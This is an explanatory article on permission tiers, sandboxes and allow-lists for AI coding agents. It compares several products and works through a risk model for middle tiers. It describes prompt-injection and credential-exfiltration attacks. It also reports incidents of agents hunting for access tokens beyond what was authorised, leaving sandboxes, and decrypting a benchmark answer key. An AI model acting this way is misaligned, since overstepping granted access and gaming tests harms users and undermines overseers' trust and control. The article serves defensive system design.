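# Permission tiers for sandboxed AI agents, and allow-listed versus open access to data

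## What a sandboxed agent is and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. It reads a file or runs a command, then uses the output to choose the next step. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing in much the same way. The user states the task in ordinary language and the model chooses the tool calls, so nobody specifies in advance which files or websites the work will involve.

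Many agents also write and run code, and code can do anything the computer permits. People who run such agents usually confine them to a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent's code can reach. The operating system or a virtual machine around the agent enforces those limits, and they apply regardless of what the model outputs. A sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced a sandbox for the company's coding agent Claude Code, explains that an agent under an attacker's control could otherwise send out secret keys over an open network, or use unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

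Products tend to package these limits as permission tiers, which are named presets that apply to the whole agent. The strictest tier might let an agent read files and do nothing else, while the loosest gives it unrestricted access. Any tier between these two is a middle tier.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that turns raw text into structured data. The code is in a private repository, and someone has reported the bug in an issue on the project's tracker. OpenAI works through a similar case in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026).

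The agent starts by reading the issue and the parser's source files. Then it runs the project's tests. The test command starts other programs, which can also read and write files, and a limit on the agent's own file-reading tool would not cover them. The Claude Code sandbox works at the level of the operating system for this reason, and Anthropic says the restrictions apply to every script and subprocess that a command starts.

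The fix needs a package, a library of code that other people have published. Installing it means running a command that contacts a package registry over the network and writes strangers' code to disk.

Next the agent looks for documentation on how one of the package's functions behaves. With open web access, which is permission to request any public internet address, it can search and follow any link that looks useful. With an allow-list, which is a list of the only destinations the sandbox can reach, it can open the documentation site only if someone has listed that site. A proxy usually enforces the list. It receives the sandbox's requests and forwards only those the list permits.

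Finally, the agent edits the parser, runs the tests again and opens a draft pull request, a proposal that the developer can review and merge. Opening the pull request sends private code out of the sandbox to the site that hosts the repository.

A single product may treat these steps differently. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the coding agent Codex can by default edit files and run commands in the working folder without asking. A command that needs the network triggers an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse that one action. For documentation lookup, the search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that in the cloud version, setup scripts run with full internet access before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline unless the user turns access on.

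### Four causes of harm

Things can go wrong at any of these steps for different reasons. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four, with examples from an internal incident log.

The first is overeager action, in which the agent understands the goal and tries to reach it, but takes more initiative than the user would approve. In one logged case, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking. The parser agent might do the same if the package registry refused its request. Anthropic considers this behaviour tricky to catch because the agent has no hostile reasoning to detect, and the action looks like ordinary problem-solving even though it goes beyond what the user authorised.

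An honest mistake is a misjudgement about what an action will affect. For example, the agent might think a shared database is a test copy and run the parser's tests against it.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text in content that the agent will read, to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions instead of the user's. The issue, the package's description and the documentation page could all contain such text.

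The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic reported that it did not currently see this in practice. That statement needs some care, because Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have left a sandbox to complete a task, and that one identified the benchmark it was running on to decrypt the answer key. Anthropic classifies these episodes as "model misbehavior", meaning harmful action that no one asked for, but does not say whether the models were overeager or misaligned. The difference is one of motive, which is hard to infer from a record of actions.

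The same article also identifies the user as a cause, which the list of four omits. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee by email to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that compare an action with the user's request could not detect the attack, because the user had typed the request. Anthropic concludes that the attack would have been stopped by a block on the outgoing connection or a file limit that kept the credentials out of reach.

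A sandbox limits all of these in the same way, whatever the cause. If credentials never enter the sandbox, no careless user, overeager agent or attacker can extract them from it. Training and monitoring a model lower the chance that it tries something harmful, but some chance remains. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a guard that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, where an attacker can look for the remaining 1%. They doubt that anyone can build provable defences on a component that behaves probabilistically.

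But a sandbox does not make any of the causes less common, and it does very little to prevent damage inside it. An agent with write access to the project folder can still ruin its contents, and a bad fix leaves the sandbox as soon as someone merges it. In OpenAI's version of the parser case, the repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved dependency and switch off a security test. OpenAI expects that the agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but that the effect won't reach production, because repository rules block the unsafe change and the agent isn't allowed to merge its own work.

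### Prompt injection and the three ingredients of data theft

Of the four causes, prompt injection has most directly shaped the design of tiers and lists. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains how it works. A language model is useful because it follows instructions in text. But everything it receives, from the user's request to the contents of a web page, ends up in one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Simon Willison, a software developer who says he coined the term, named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats a visitor's input as a command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user tricks the model directly.

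Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents need instructions they find during a task, such as a tool's documentation, which is meant to change what an agent does. The parser agent, for example, has to use the package's installation notes. Teaching models to ignore all such instructions would therefore not be a fix. Useful and hostile instructions differ in where they came from and how far they shift the task, and current agents have little dependable information about where an instruction came from.

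An attacker can use prompt injection for exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. Willison argues that this becomes easy when an agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The untrusted content contains the attacker's instructions, which tell the agent to send the private data out. In the parser task, these three conditions arise at different steps.

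| Step | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | No | Yes, if outsiders can file issues | Only if the agent fetches it itself |
| Read the code, run the tests | Yes | Some, in text that others contributed | Only if commands have network access |
| Install the package | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Look up documentation | Not needed | Yes | Yes, if it requests live pages |
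| Open the draft pull request | Yes | No | Yes |

Hardly any step needs private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out all at once, but the task as a whole has all three, because what the agent read at the first step is still in its context at the last. An agent that can only fetch web pages can still leak data, because any web request can carry data to whoever runs the receiving server. Willison's examples from mid-2025 include Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitLab's Duo chatbot and GitHub's official connector for agents. The GitHub connector combined all three in a single tool, since it could read public issues that anyone may file, open private repositories and create pull requests.

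Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the attack. The parser agent can't do its job without the private code, and the issue and the documentation are hard to do without, which leaves its ability to send data out. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, calls this by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful, and vendors usually fixed the flaws he had collected by restricting it.

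Anthropic disputes how much of the danger remains. In August 2026 the company published an outside evaluation in which no injection attempt succeeded against its newest models running with an automatic reviewer, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Willison would like to see more independent confirmation. His counterexample is the installation of a malicious package, which can do its damage when its own code runs. He is not sure how any reviewer could protect against that. The objection seems good, because the command under review may look like any other installation. A network limit would still apply to the package's code while it ran.

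### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule, and credits both Willison and an older rule from Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
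- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously. It needs at least some supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. Deleting a database sends nothing to anyone, so Willison's three ingredients don't cover it, but Meta's rule counts it as a change of state. Willison welcomed the extension in *Prompt injection*, a series of posts on his weblog, but objected that Meta's diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any system that matters, so an agent without it can make changes only where the damage is unimportant, such as inside a tight sandbox. Meta changed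 the label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, combining [A] and [C] is tolerable only because something like a sandbox keeps the agent away from everything sensitive.

The parser agent, with network access and an issue written by a stranger, has all three properties. Its operator could drop [A] by filtering what the agent reads by author, as Meta proposes for a coding agent with access to production systems. To drop [C], the operator could close the network or require a person to approve each outgoing action. An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another partway through. Meta describes one that starts on the open internet with no private data, then permanently loses its outside connection before it touches internal systems. Codex's cloud version follows a similar order, except that setup scripts do the online part instead of the agent.

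The rule and the three ingredients largely leave out the other causes of harm. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the things its rule does not address. An overeager agent that has private data and a way to send it out can disclose that data with no attacker involved. In one entry in Anthropic's log, an agent tried to share a script for debugging by posting it on a public code-sharing page.

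### How many tiers, and listed or open

Anyone who offers a sandboxed agent therefore has two decisions to make. One is whether to provide only a closed permission tier and an unrestricted one, or to add tiers between them. A tier is fixed before the work begins, but the access an agent needs depends on the task and can change from one request to the next. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent first to comment on an issue in a project tracker and then to summarise it, which requires different permissions.

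The other decision is where the agent can get data. The parser agent could get its documentation from a short list of approved sites or from anywhere on the web. Agents doing other kinds of work face the same choice between open browsing and reference data services. These services are maintained sources of records with a fixed query interface, such as a protein database or a statistics office's tables.

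The choice of permission tier is linked to the choice between allow-listed and open access because middle tiers usually include an allow-list. A fully closed tier has no network access and an unrestricted tier allows every destination, so neither needs a list. Codex's internet access can be turned off, limited to a list of domains, or opened to all domains. For its own staff, OpenAI uses a network policy between those extremes, which allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

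The safety such a tier provides depends on its list. When OpenAI introduced the setting, Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, approved of it being off by default and of the option to list domains. He was less comfortable with the ready-made list for installing packages, because any of its 71 domains might offer a way to send data out.

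## How a tier combines file, network and approval limits

A domain list covers only one part of what a tier controls. A tier also fixes which files the agent can reach and which actions have to wait for someone's permission. These are three separate settings:

- The file setting determines what the agent's code can read, change or delete.
- The network setting determines which outside addresses that code can contact.
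- The approval setting determines when the agent must stop and ask before it acts.

The file and network settings together limit what the agent can access. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a UT Austin lecture on coding agents, separates these limits from approval settings, which determine when the agent must ask for permission. OpenAI's *Sandbox* divides Codex's controls in the same way.

### How the computer enforces file and network limits

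When Codex runs a command, the operating system starts it with fewer permissions than the user has, and every program the command launches inherits the same limits. macOS and Linux have tools for this, but Windows had nothing that suited a coding agent. Its native sandbox was designed for apps whose needs are known exactly in advance, whereas an agent uses whatever tools the task requires. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (Wiesen) describes how OpenAI built its own sandbox.

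Windows ties file permissions to identities, and each folder has a list of the identities that can change it. To limit file changes, OpenAI created an identity just for the sandbox and gave it write access to the project folder. A sandboxed command must pass two checks before it can change a file. The account that runs the command needs permission, and so does at least one identity on a short list attached to the command, which includes the sandbox's own. A command that tries to change a folder elsewhere on the machine will normally fail the second check, even if the developer can change that folder by hand.

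OpenAI took two attempts to build the network limit. The first version changed settings that developer tools usually follow, so that their connections would fail. Wiesen calls this "advisory" because a program could ignore the settings, and many harmless programs would. OpenAI then wanted to use the Windows firewall, but it could not target only the sandboxed commands while they ran under the developer's own account. The current version creates two extra accounts, one with its outbound traffic blocked and one without, and runs the agent's commands under one of them. Setting it up requires administrator rights.

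An operator can also put the whole agent inside a container or a virtual machine. A container has its own view of files and processes but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host computer. The sandboxes described in Docker's *Isolation layers* are small virtual machines, each with its own kernel. According to University of Cambridge guidance on these sandboxes, an agent inside one can reach the files of the project it was started from, the network as far as the current policy allows, and anything the user deliberately brings in. It cannot reach the host's other files, running programs or secrets. This is a stronger barrier, but it separates the agent from the developer's normal working environment. Wiesen rejected Windows's disposable virtual machine partly because Codex has to work with the user's actual files and tools.

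### Why approval is a different kind of limit

A file or network limit applies the same rule to every request, whatever the agent's reason for making it. An approval prompt passes the decision to a person or an automatic reviewer, who may get it wrong. Once either approves a command that needs to run outside the sandbox, the sandbox no longer protects against a mistake in that command.

Anthropic explains that Claude Code, the program that runs the model and its tools, enforces approval rules, and that nothing written in a prompt changes what the program allows. But the rules cover only the agent's tool calls, not the programs those calls start. Rules that match the wording of a command can also miss a different command with the same effect. The UT Austin lecture describes these rules as guardrails against accidents. The operating-system sandbox does cover launched programs, but it is off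 by default in Claude Code.

A firm boundary also lets an agent ask for approval less often, because routine commands can't do much outside it. Wiesen writes that before Codex had a Windows sandbox, users had to choose between approving nearly every command, even reads, and giving the agent full access with no approval. They had no middle tier because nothing on the machine could enforce one.

### Four schemes compared

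Codex is renaming its tiers. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes permission profiles, a beta feature that replaces the older sandbox modes and has three built-in profiles. The approval setting remains separate. Its common values are `untrusted`, which requires approval for any command outside a trusted set; `on-request`, which requires approval when the agent needs to cross the sandbox boundary; and `never`, which turns off approval requests.

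Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* lists four for OpenClaw, an agent that people can also command through messaging apps. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, proposes five tiers matched to an agent's role and implements them in software called Rel(AI)Build. The table shows Codex's first two profiles with `on-request` approval and its third with `never`.

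| Scheme | Tier | What runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | `:read-only` | Reading files | Codex asks |
| Codex | `:workspace` | Reading; edits and commands within the project folder, offline | Codex asks |
| Codex | `:danger-full-access` | Everything | None left |
| Claude Code | Manual | Reading files | A person decides |
| Claude Code | `acceptEdits` | Reading; edits and common file commands in the working folder | A person decides |
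| Claude Code | `plan` | Reading; commands that an automatic reviewer passes, where available | Edits wait until a person approves the plan |
| Claude Code | `auto` | Reading; edits in the working folder | An automatic reviewer decides |
| Claude Code | `dontAsk` | Pre-approved tools and read-only commands | Refused |
| Claude Code | `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | A few actions still need a person |
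| OpenClaw | `read-only` | Reading in the session's folder | Refused |
| OpenClaw | `guarded` | Reading and writing in the session's folder; listed commands | A person decides |
| OpenClaw | `workspace` | Reading and writing in the session's folder | An automatic reviewer allows, refuses or asks a person |
| OpenClaw | `full` | Everything | None left |
| Rel(AI)Build | `readonly` | Reading and searching | Refused |
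| Rel(AI)Build | `scribe` | Reading; writing in declared folders | Refused |
| Rel(AI)Build | `operations` | Reading, writing and commands, for deployment work | Refused |
| Rel(AI)Build | `specialist` | Reading, writing and commands, for coding and analysis | Refused |
| Rel(AI)Build | `orchestrator` | Any tool | None left |

Tier names are a poor guide to the limits. A "workspace" tier in Codex has no network access, while OpenClaw's "workspace" tier has the same file access as `guarded` and differs in who reviews commands. In Claude Code, `dontAsk` and `bypassPermissions` both run with few or no prompts, but `dontAsk` refuses actions nobody has approved, while `bypassPermissions` allows almost all of them.

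The default tiers differ just as much. Codex recommends the workspace tier for folders under version control, where a developer can undo changes, and read-only for other folders. OpenClaw gives full access unless someone has configured it or set up a sandbox. Claude Code's settings files still use the value `default` for Manual mode, but most interactive users now start in auto mode. Anthropic made that change in version 2.1.283 for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, while scripted runs start in Manual.

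Codex's ladder is the only one of the four with a network limit built into its tiers. Claude Code's modes mostly control approval. Anthropic states that the modes determine whether Claude asks before an action, while the sandbox and any outer container determine what the action can reach. Claude Code's bypass mode removes prompts and relies on the user to supply isolation. Anthropic tells people to use it only in containers or virtual machines. By contrast, Codex's full access removes the file and network limits themselves. OpenClaw's modes set file access and the reviewer, while separate settings control the sandbox.

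Rel(AI)Build checks an agent's list of tools when someone installs the agent's definition, and rejects the definition if the list includes tools that its tier doesn't permit. After that, enforcement depends on the product that runs the agent. According to Madatha, Claude Code refuses tools outside the list, while several other products, including Codex, do little or nothing to enforce limits written into an agent definition. Madatha's check on where an agent may write applies only to the `scribe` tier, which has no access to the command line. The check would be much less effective for higher tiers, whose agents can change files by running commands.

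Madatha checked that the software blocks planted violations, but not whether it makes development safer or slower. Madatha also surveyed 6,145 agent configuration files from public GitHub repositories. Fewer than 1% declared any permission limits, compared with 33% of the files that define automated workflows in GitHub Actions. Madatha calls this result indicative because the detection method was fragile and found only 31 genuine cases. The low figure also does not show that most agents run without limits, because users can keep limits in personal settings, which a survey of public repositories would miss.

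### Why Codex reads widely, writes narrowly and stays offline

Codex's default tier lets the agent read files almost anywhere on the computer but restricts writing and network access. Wiesen describes the limit on writing as a compromise between an unsafe agent and one that constantly has to ask for approval. Some folders inside the project also stay read-only, including those that hold its version history and Codex's settings. OpenAI blocks network access to stop malicious code from exfiltrating data.

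The case for broad read access is more practical. OpenAI expects the sandbox to have the same read access as the user, and Wiesen points out that many simple reads would otherwise fail. For example, the new Windows accounts could not open the developer's profile folder, so the setup program grants them access to it and to the folders that hold Windows and installed programs. This keeps ordinary tools working, but it also lets the agent read many private files.

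Broad read access is therefore much safer with the network closed. A user who turns on network access can give the agent all three of Willison's ingredients at once, even though the tier's name and file limits stay the same. According to OpenAI's documentation, network access under the older settings is unrestricted once turned on, unless the user also enables a separate proxy feature.

OpenAI limits which tiers its own staff can choose. Its published internal configuration permits the read-only and workspace modes but leaves out full access.

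### Grading each kind of isolation separately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has a particular need for flexible sandboxes. Its evaluators run agents that might damage a system by accident, and sometimes ask them to try to escape. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which the institute published in August 2025, includes a protocol that classifies isolation along three axes:

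- Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code.
- Host isolation prevents the model from escaping into the computer that runs the sandbox, or compromising it.
- Network isolation controls the model's contact with outside systems, including the internet.

AISI argues that evaluators can't easily predict which tools a model will need, how well it will use them or whether it will pursue misaligned goals. Existing sandboxes were too rigid to handle this uncertainty. Some could run Python code securely but kept the agent from using files or the internet. Separate axes let evaluators match the isolation to the risks of each evaluation. The toolkit supports this with three plugins for Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. One runs groups of containers, another handles larger and more complex environments, and the third uses virtual machines for high-risk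 tests. Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it.

The axes only partly match the three settings of a coding agent's tier. They do not include approval, and host isolation describes the strength of the barrier, which a label such as "read-only" does not specify. An agent with full access inside a well-isolated virtual machine may threaten the host less than an agent with modest permissions running directly on it. The first agent can still leak anything inside its virtual machine, and OpenAI gives the same warning about running Codex with full access in a container. The barrier can also have flaws, and in March 2026 AISI introduced a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes.

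METR, a research organisation that also evaluates AI models, keeps isolation and internet access as separate settings in its own platform. An evaluator can put a strong barrier around the host and still allow access to every internet domain, or only to a named few. A single scale from "closed" to "open" would not offer strict isolation together with open web access.

### Twenty-seven combinations

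A little arithmetic shows how much a single scale leaves out. Suppose each of the three settings has three values:

| Setting | Tightest | Middle | Loosest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Read only | Write in the project | Write anywhere |
| Network | Off | Listed addresses | Any address |
| Approval | Ask before every action | Ask at the boundary | Never ask |

With three settings each for file, network and approval limits, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. A product with three tiers offers 11% of them, and one with four tiers offers 15%. If a product already offers the tightest and loosest combinations, its designer can choose a middle tier from the other 25.

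Adding tiers helps only to a limited extent, because even the longest possible ladder leaves out most combinations of file, network and approval limits. Each step up a ladder should loosen at least one setting and tighten none. Each setting has three levels, so moving from the tightest combination to the loosest one level at a time takes six steps. The longest ladder therefore has seven tiers and omits the other 20 of the 27 combinations.

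The count is a simplification. An agent that can write anywhere and contact any address has no boundary to cross, so "ask at the boundary" and "never ask" have the same effect. Few people would want some of the other combinations. But real settings have far more than three values, because a user can name individual folders and domains.

A literature search shows the difficulty of combining file, network and approval limits in one tier. Suppose an agent reads a researcher's notes and then looks for relevant papers across many websites. It needs wide web access but has no reason to change any files. In Codex's read-only tier, commands that use the network need approval, so the researcher might face repeated prompts. The search tool avoids these prompts, but by default it searches only OpenAI's index. Full access would open the web to the agent, but would also let it change or delete everything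 on the computer.

The second task is an offline build, in which an agent compiles a program from code and packages already on the machine. The agent has to write many files and run long commands, but it doesn't need the web. Codex's workspace tier suits this well because the tier itself excludes network access. OpenClaw's `guarded` and `workspace` modes allow the file writes but don't block network access. In Claude Code, `acceptEdits` covers only edits and simple file commands, so the build command would normally trigger a prompt. Auto mode avoids most prompts, but Anthropic says the mode's reviewer allows read-only web requests by default. To keep the build offline, the user has to configure the sandbox as well as choose a mode.

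The literature search needs a looser network setting than the build but a tighter file setting, so a tier that fits one task exactly can't rank above or below a tier that fits the other. A ladder of tiers therefore can't include an exact fit for both tasks, however many tiers it has.

Fewer prompts don't always mean more risk. A developer who leaves the build running overnight won't be there to answer prompts, so the agent might be set never to ask for approval. OpenAI allows this setting, `never`, with every sandbox mode, and the agent then does what it can within its limits. In the build's case, that agent is still far more confined than one with open web access and a person approving its requests.

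### Building a tier for the task

Permission profiles let a Codex user set file and network limits separately. A file rule sets a path to `read`, `write` or `deny`. A more specific rule overrides a broader one, and if two rules name the same path, `deny` overrides `write` and `write` overrides `read`. A developer can therefore make a project folder writable, keep one folder inside it read-only and deny all access to files that hold passwords. A profile can also list domains to allow or deny, and `deny` again takes precedence.

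The sample profiles in OpenAI's documentation come close to fitting both tasks. One allows writing in the project with the network off, which matches the offline build. Another makes files read-only and allows a single network address. It would suit the literature search if a wildcard for all public sites replaced that address, but it would still be risky if the agent could read the researcher's whole computer. A third sample blocks reading outside the project, except for files that common tools need. Adding that restriction to the literature search would leave an attacker little to steal beyond the notes.

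OpenAI has limited the risks of custom profiles. It advises users to build on one of the two restricted profiles, so that the existing protections carry over, and Codex doesn't accept full access as a starting point. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system can't enforce the profile. Administrators can restrict staff to a list of approved profiles, which blocks all others, including any that OpenAI adds in later versions.

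The profiles govern only the commands that Codex runs on the user's machine. Connected apps, browser tools and commands that someone has approved to run outside the sandbox have their own controls, so an agent with an offline profile may still be able to reach the internet. OpenAI also warns that files remain after the session that produced them. A build script that the agent edits offline can contact any address once the developer runs it outside the sandbox.

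## When a middle tier lowers risk and when it raises it

A custom profile can fit a task closely, but someone has to write it, and many users will choose a preset instead. Designers therefore still have to decide whether to offer a preset between the closed tier and the unrestricted one. A middle tier gives some agents less access than they would otherwise have, but it can give others more. Its effect on risk depends on how people choose between tiers and how much the middle tier actually blocks.

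### The case for a middle tier

Tasks differ in the access they need, as the literature search and the offline build did. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives another example of a coding assistant that may not need a broad web search tool if it already has curated access to the latest software documentation.

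The second premise is that a two-tier system gives most of these tasks too much access. An agent that has to download one package can't work offline, so it gets the whole internet, and often the file limits are lifted too. That violates the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the access its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included this among eight design principles for secure computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege.

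*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, illustrates the danger with a hypothetical company. The company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's permissions, so the attacker can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action.

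The third premise is that people will switch to full access if the closed tier is too restrictive to work in. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability, protection has to be easy enough that people apply it routinely and correctly. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, expect people to reject or disable controls that are too burdensome. Wiesen's account of Codex before it had a Windows sandbox fits this premise, but it doesn't include a count of users who gave up approval altogether. Better evidence comes from older permission systems and from measurements of how people answer prompts.

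Together, the three premises show that people have a use for a tier between closed and unrestricted. For that tier to lower risk, it must also be substantially safer than the open tier, and tasks that were fine in the closed tier must stay there.

### The case against

Each added tier gives people one more wrong option for every task. Mistakes also tend to leave the agent with too much access. Someone who picks too tight a tier finds out at the first blocked request and switches to a looser one, but someone who picks too loose a tier gets the work done and never notices.

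Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that a system refuse everything except what someone has permitted, as an allow-list does. A mistake in such a system usually causes a refusal, which people soon report. If the system instead permits everything except what someone has excluded, a mistake gives access that nobody notices. An allow-list can also give access by mistake, though. Users complain when a site is missing but rarely when a site should not be there, so lists are likely to grow.

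A middle tier can also need more machinery than the tiers above and below it, because only an allow-listed tier needs a proxy, a list and someone to maintain both. This conflicts with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism, which is to keep the design as small and simple as possible. They reasoned that ordinary use doesn't reveal faults in protection, because ordinary users don't attempt forbidden access. Someone has to find the faults by inspection, which is practical only for a small design. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* also argues that a simpler design is easier to test and validate.

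Adding tiers quickly increases the testing burden. A vendor that supports three operating systems and two models has 12 configurations to test with two tiers and 24 with four. An editable list adds many more, because a listed tier, unlike the closed tier, varies with each customer's list. The vendor can test the standard list, but not all the lists that customers will write.

This objection applies more strongly to a middle tier that introduces a new mechanism, such as a proxy or an automatic reviewer. A tier that just makes a different folder writable can use the existing enforcement, so it adds only a setting.

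Finally, a middle tier may feel safer than it is. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms can lead to false confidence in the whole system. A user who sees the label "restricted" may let the agent read more private files, or check its work less carefully. Meta changed its wording from "safe" to "lower risk" in response to this kind of problem. We would need to measure how much labels change behaviour to know whether the effect is large.

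Saltzer and Schroeder didn't rank their principles, and described them as warnings rather than absolute rules. Least privilege favours a middle tier, while economy of mechanism counts against one. Psychological acceptability can support either choice, because a usable middle tier gives people less reason to turn protection off, but having more tiers makes it harder to choose the right one.

### A worked example

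An invented example can combine these effects. None of its numbers are measurements. Suppose an organisation has 100 tasks for its agents:

- 50 need no network access;
- 45 need only sources that someone could list in advance;
- 5 need the open web.

Exposure here means the expected harm from a task, which depends on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. This example assigns each task an exposure of 1 unit in the open tier and 0 in the closed tier. With only these two tiers, the 50 tasks that need a network all run in the open tier, so total exposure is 50.

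Now the organisation adds a middle tier with an allow-list. Three quantities determine what happens:

- *r* is the exposure of one task in the middle tier. If *r* is 0, the list stops all harm, and if *r* is 1, the tier is no safer than open access.
- *q* is the share of the 45 listed-source tasks that people move to the open tier because the list blocked something.
- *d* is the share of the 50 offline tasks that drift up into the middle tier, where they have access they don't need.

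Total exposure is then:

**5 + 45[*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*] + 50*dr***

The 5 represents the tasks that need the open web. The middle term covers the 45 listed-source tasks, some in the open tier and the rest in the middle tier. The last term is the exposure that drift adds.

If *q* = 0.3, *r* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.5, blocked requests push 13.5 tasks into the open tier, which adds 13.5 units. The other 31.5 listed-source tasks add 6.3, and the 25 tasks that drifted add 5. The total is 29.8, well below the two-tier design's 50.

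If the list is much leakier, with *r* = 0.8, the same calculation gives 63.7. The middle tier now raises total risk, even though each task in it is still safer than it would be in the open tier. Moving 31.5 tasks down from open access cuts risk by only 6.3 units, while moving 25 up from the closed tier adds 20.

The middle tier lowers exposure only if *r* is below this threshold:

**45(1 − *q*) / [45(1 − *q*) + 50*d*]**

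With *q* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.56. If no offline tasks drift up, the threshold is 1, so any list that blocks some harm is an improvement. Three tiers can be worse than two only because of drift. Blocked requests alone can't make them worse, because at most they return all 45 tasks to the open tier, where a two-tier system would have put them. With *r* = 0.8, the benefit disappears if just eight of the 50 offline tasks drift up. With *r* = 0.2, the total would be only 34.8 even if all 50 did.

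A longer list blocks fewer requests, which lowers *q*, but each added site may raise *r*. Suppose the organisation extends the list until *q* falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Exposure drops from 29.8 to 22.6 if *r* stays at 0.2, but rises to 35.7 if the new sites raise *r* to 0.4. An operator who judges a list only by how few complaints it causes could easily add such sites without noticing the increase in exposure.

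The comparison understates the benefit of the middle tier because it assumes that, with only two tiers, all 50 offline tasks stay in the closed tier. Under the third premise, many won't. If people find the closed tier unusable and move 30% of those tasks to full access, the two-tier total rises to 65. Even the leaky middle tier would then give a slightly lower total, provided that those tasks moved to the middle tier once it existed.

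### Leaving out the open tier

The organisation could instead offer only the closed and listed tiers. The five tasks that need the open web would go undone. The outcome of the 13.5 tasks that hit blocked requests would depend on whether someone adds the missing sources to the list. The table assumes *q* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.5, as before, and that adding sources leaves *r* unchanged.

| Design | Exposure if *r* = 0.2 | Exposure if *r* = 0.8 | Tasks undone |
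|---|---|---|---|
| Closed and open | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Closed, listed and open | 29.8 | 63.7 | 0 |
| Closed and listed, missing sources added | 14 | 56 | 5 |
| Closed and listed, blocked tasks abandoned | 11.3 | 45.2 | 18.5 |

With a tight list and missing sources added, removing the open tier cuts exposure by 15.8 units but makes five tasks impossible to complete. Those five tasks account for only 5 of the units. The other 10.8 come from tasks that never needed the open web but would have moved there after a blocked request. With a leaky list, exposure is still higher than in the closed-and-open design, even after the open tier is removed, because so many offline tasks have moved up to the middle tier.

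Leaving tasks undone also has a downside, and someone might run them on a laptop with no sandbox, which would add exposure that the table leaves out.

Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells automation software, uses a related design for its internal IT requests, which IMDA presents as a case study. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put the requests into three tiers:

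| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them without an engineer |
| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections, correcting data mappings | Propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes | Nothing |

These tiers limit actions and approvals rather than network access, so the percentages can't go into the formula. But the scheme addresses drift, because the company assigns types of request to tiers in advance instead of letting each user choose. The agent still has to classify each request, and it may do so wrongly. A reviewer checks a sample of the automated cases every two weeks.

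Dayos treats everything in its lowest tier as reversible. That seems too generous for access requests, because withdrawing access doesn't undo what someone has already read. IMDA reports that the switch saved the company $121,000 a year in licences, but gives no error rate for the tiers.

### Permissions computed for each task

Instead of using fixed tiers, a system could work out a new set of permissions for each request. In the example, perfect assignment would reduce *q* and *d* to zero and leave an exposure of 5 + 45*r*. That is 14 with the tight list and 41 with the leaky one, both lower than in the two-tier design. Permissions for a single task could also lower *r*, since the list might need only one address.

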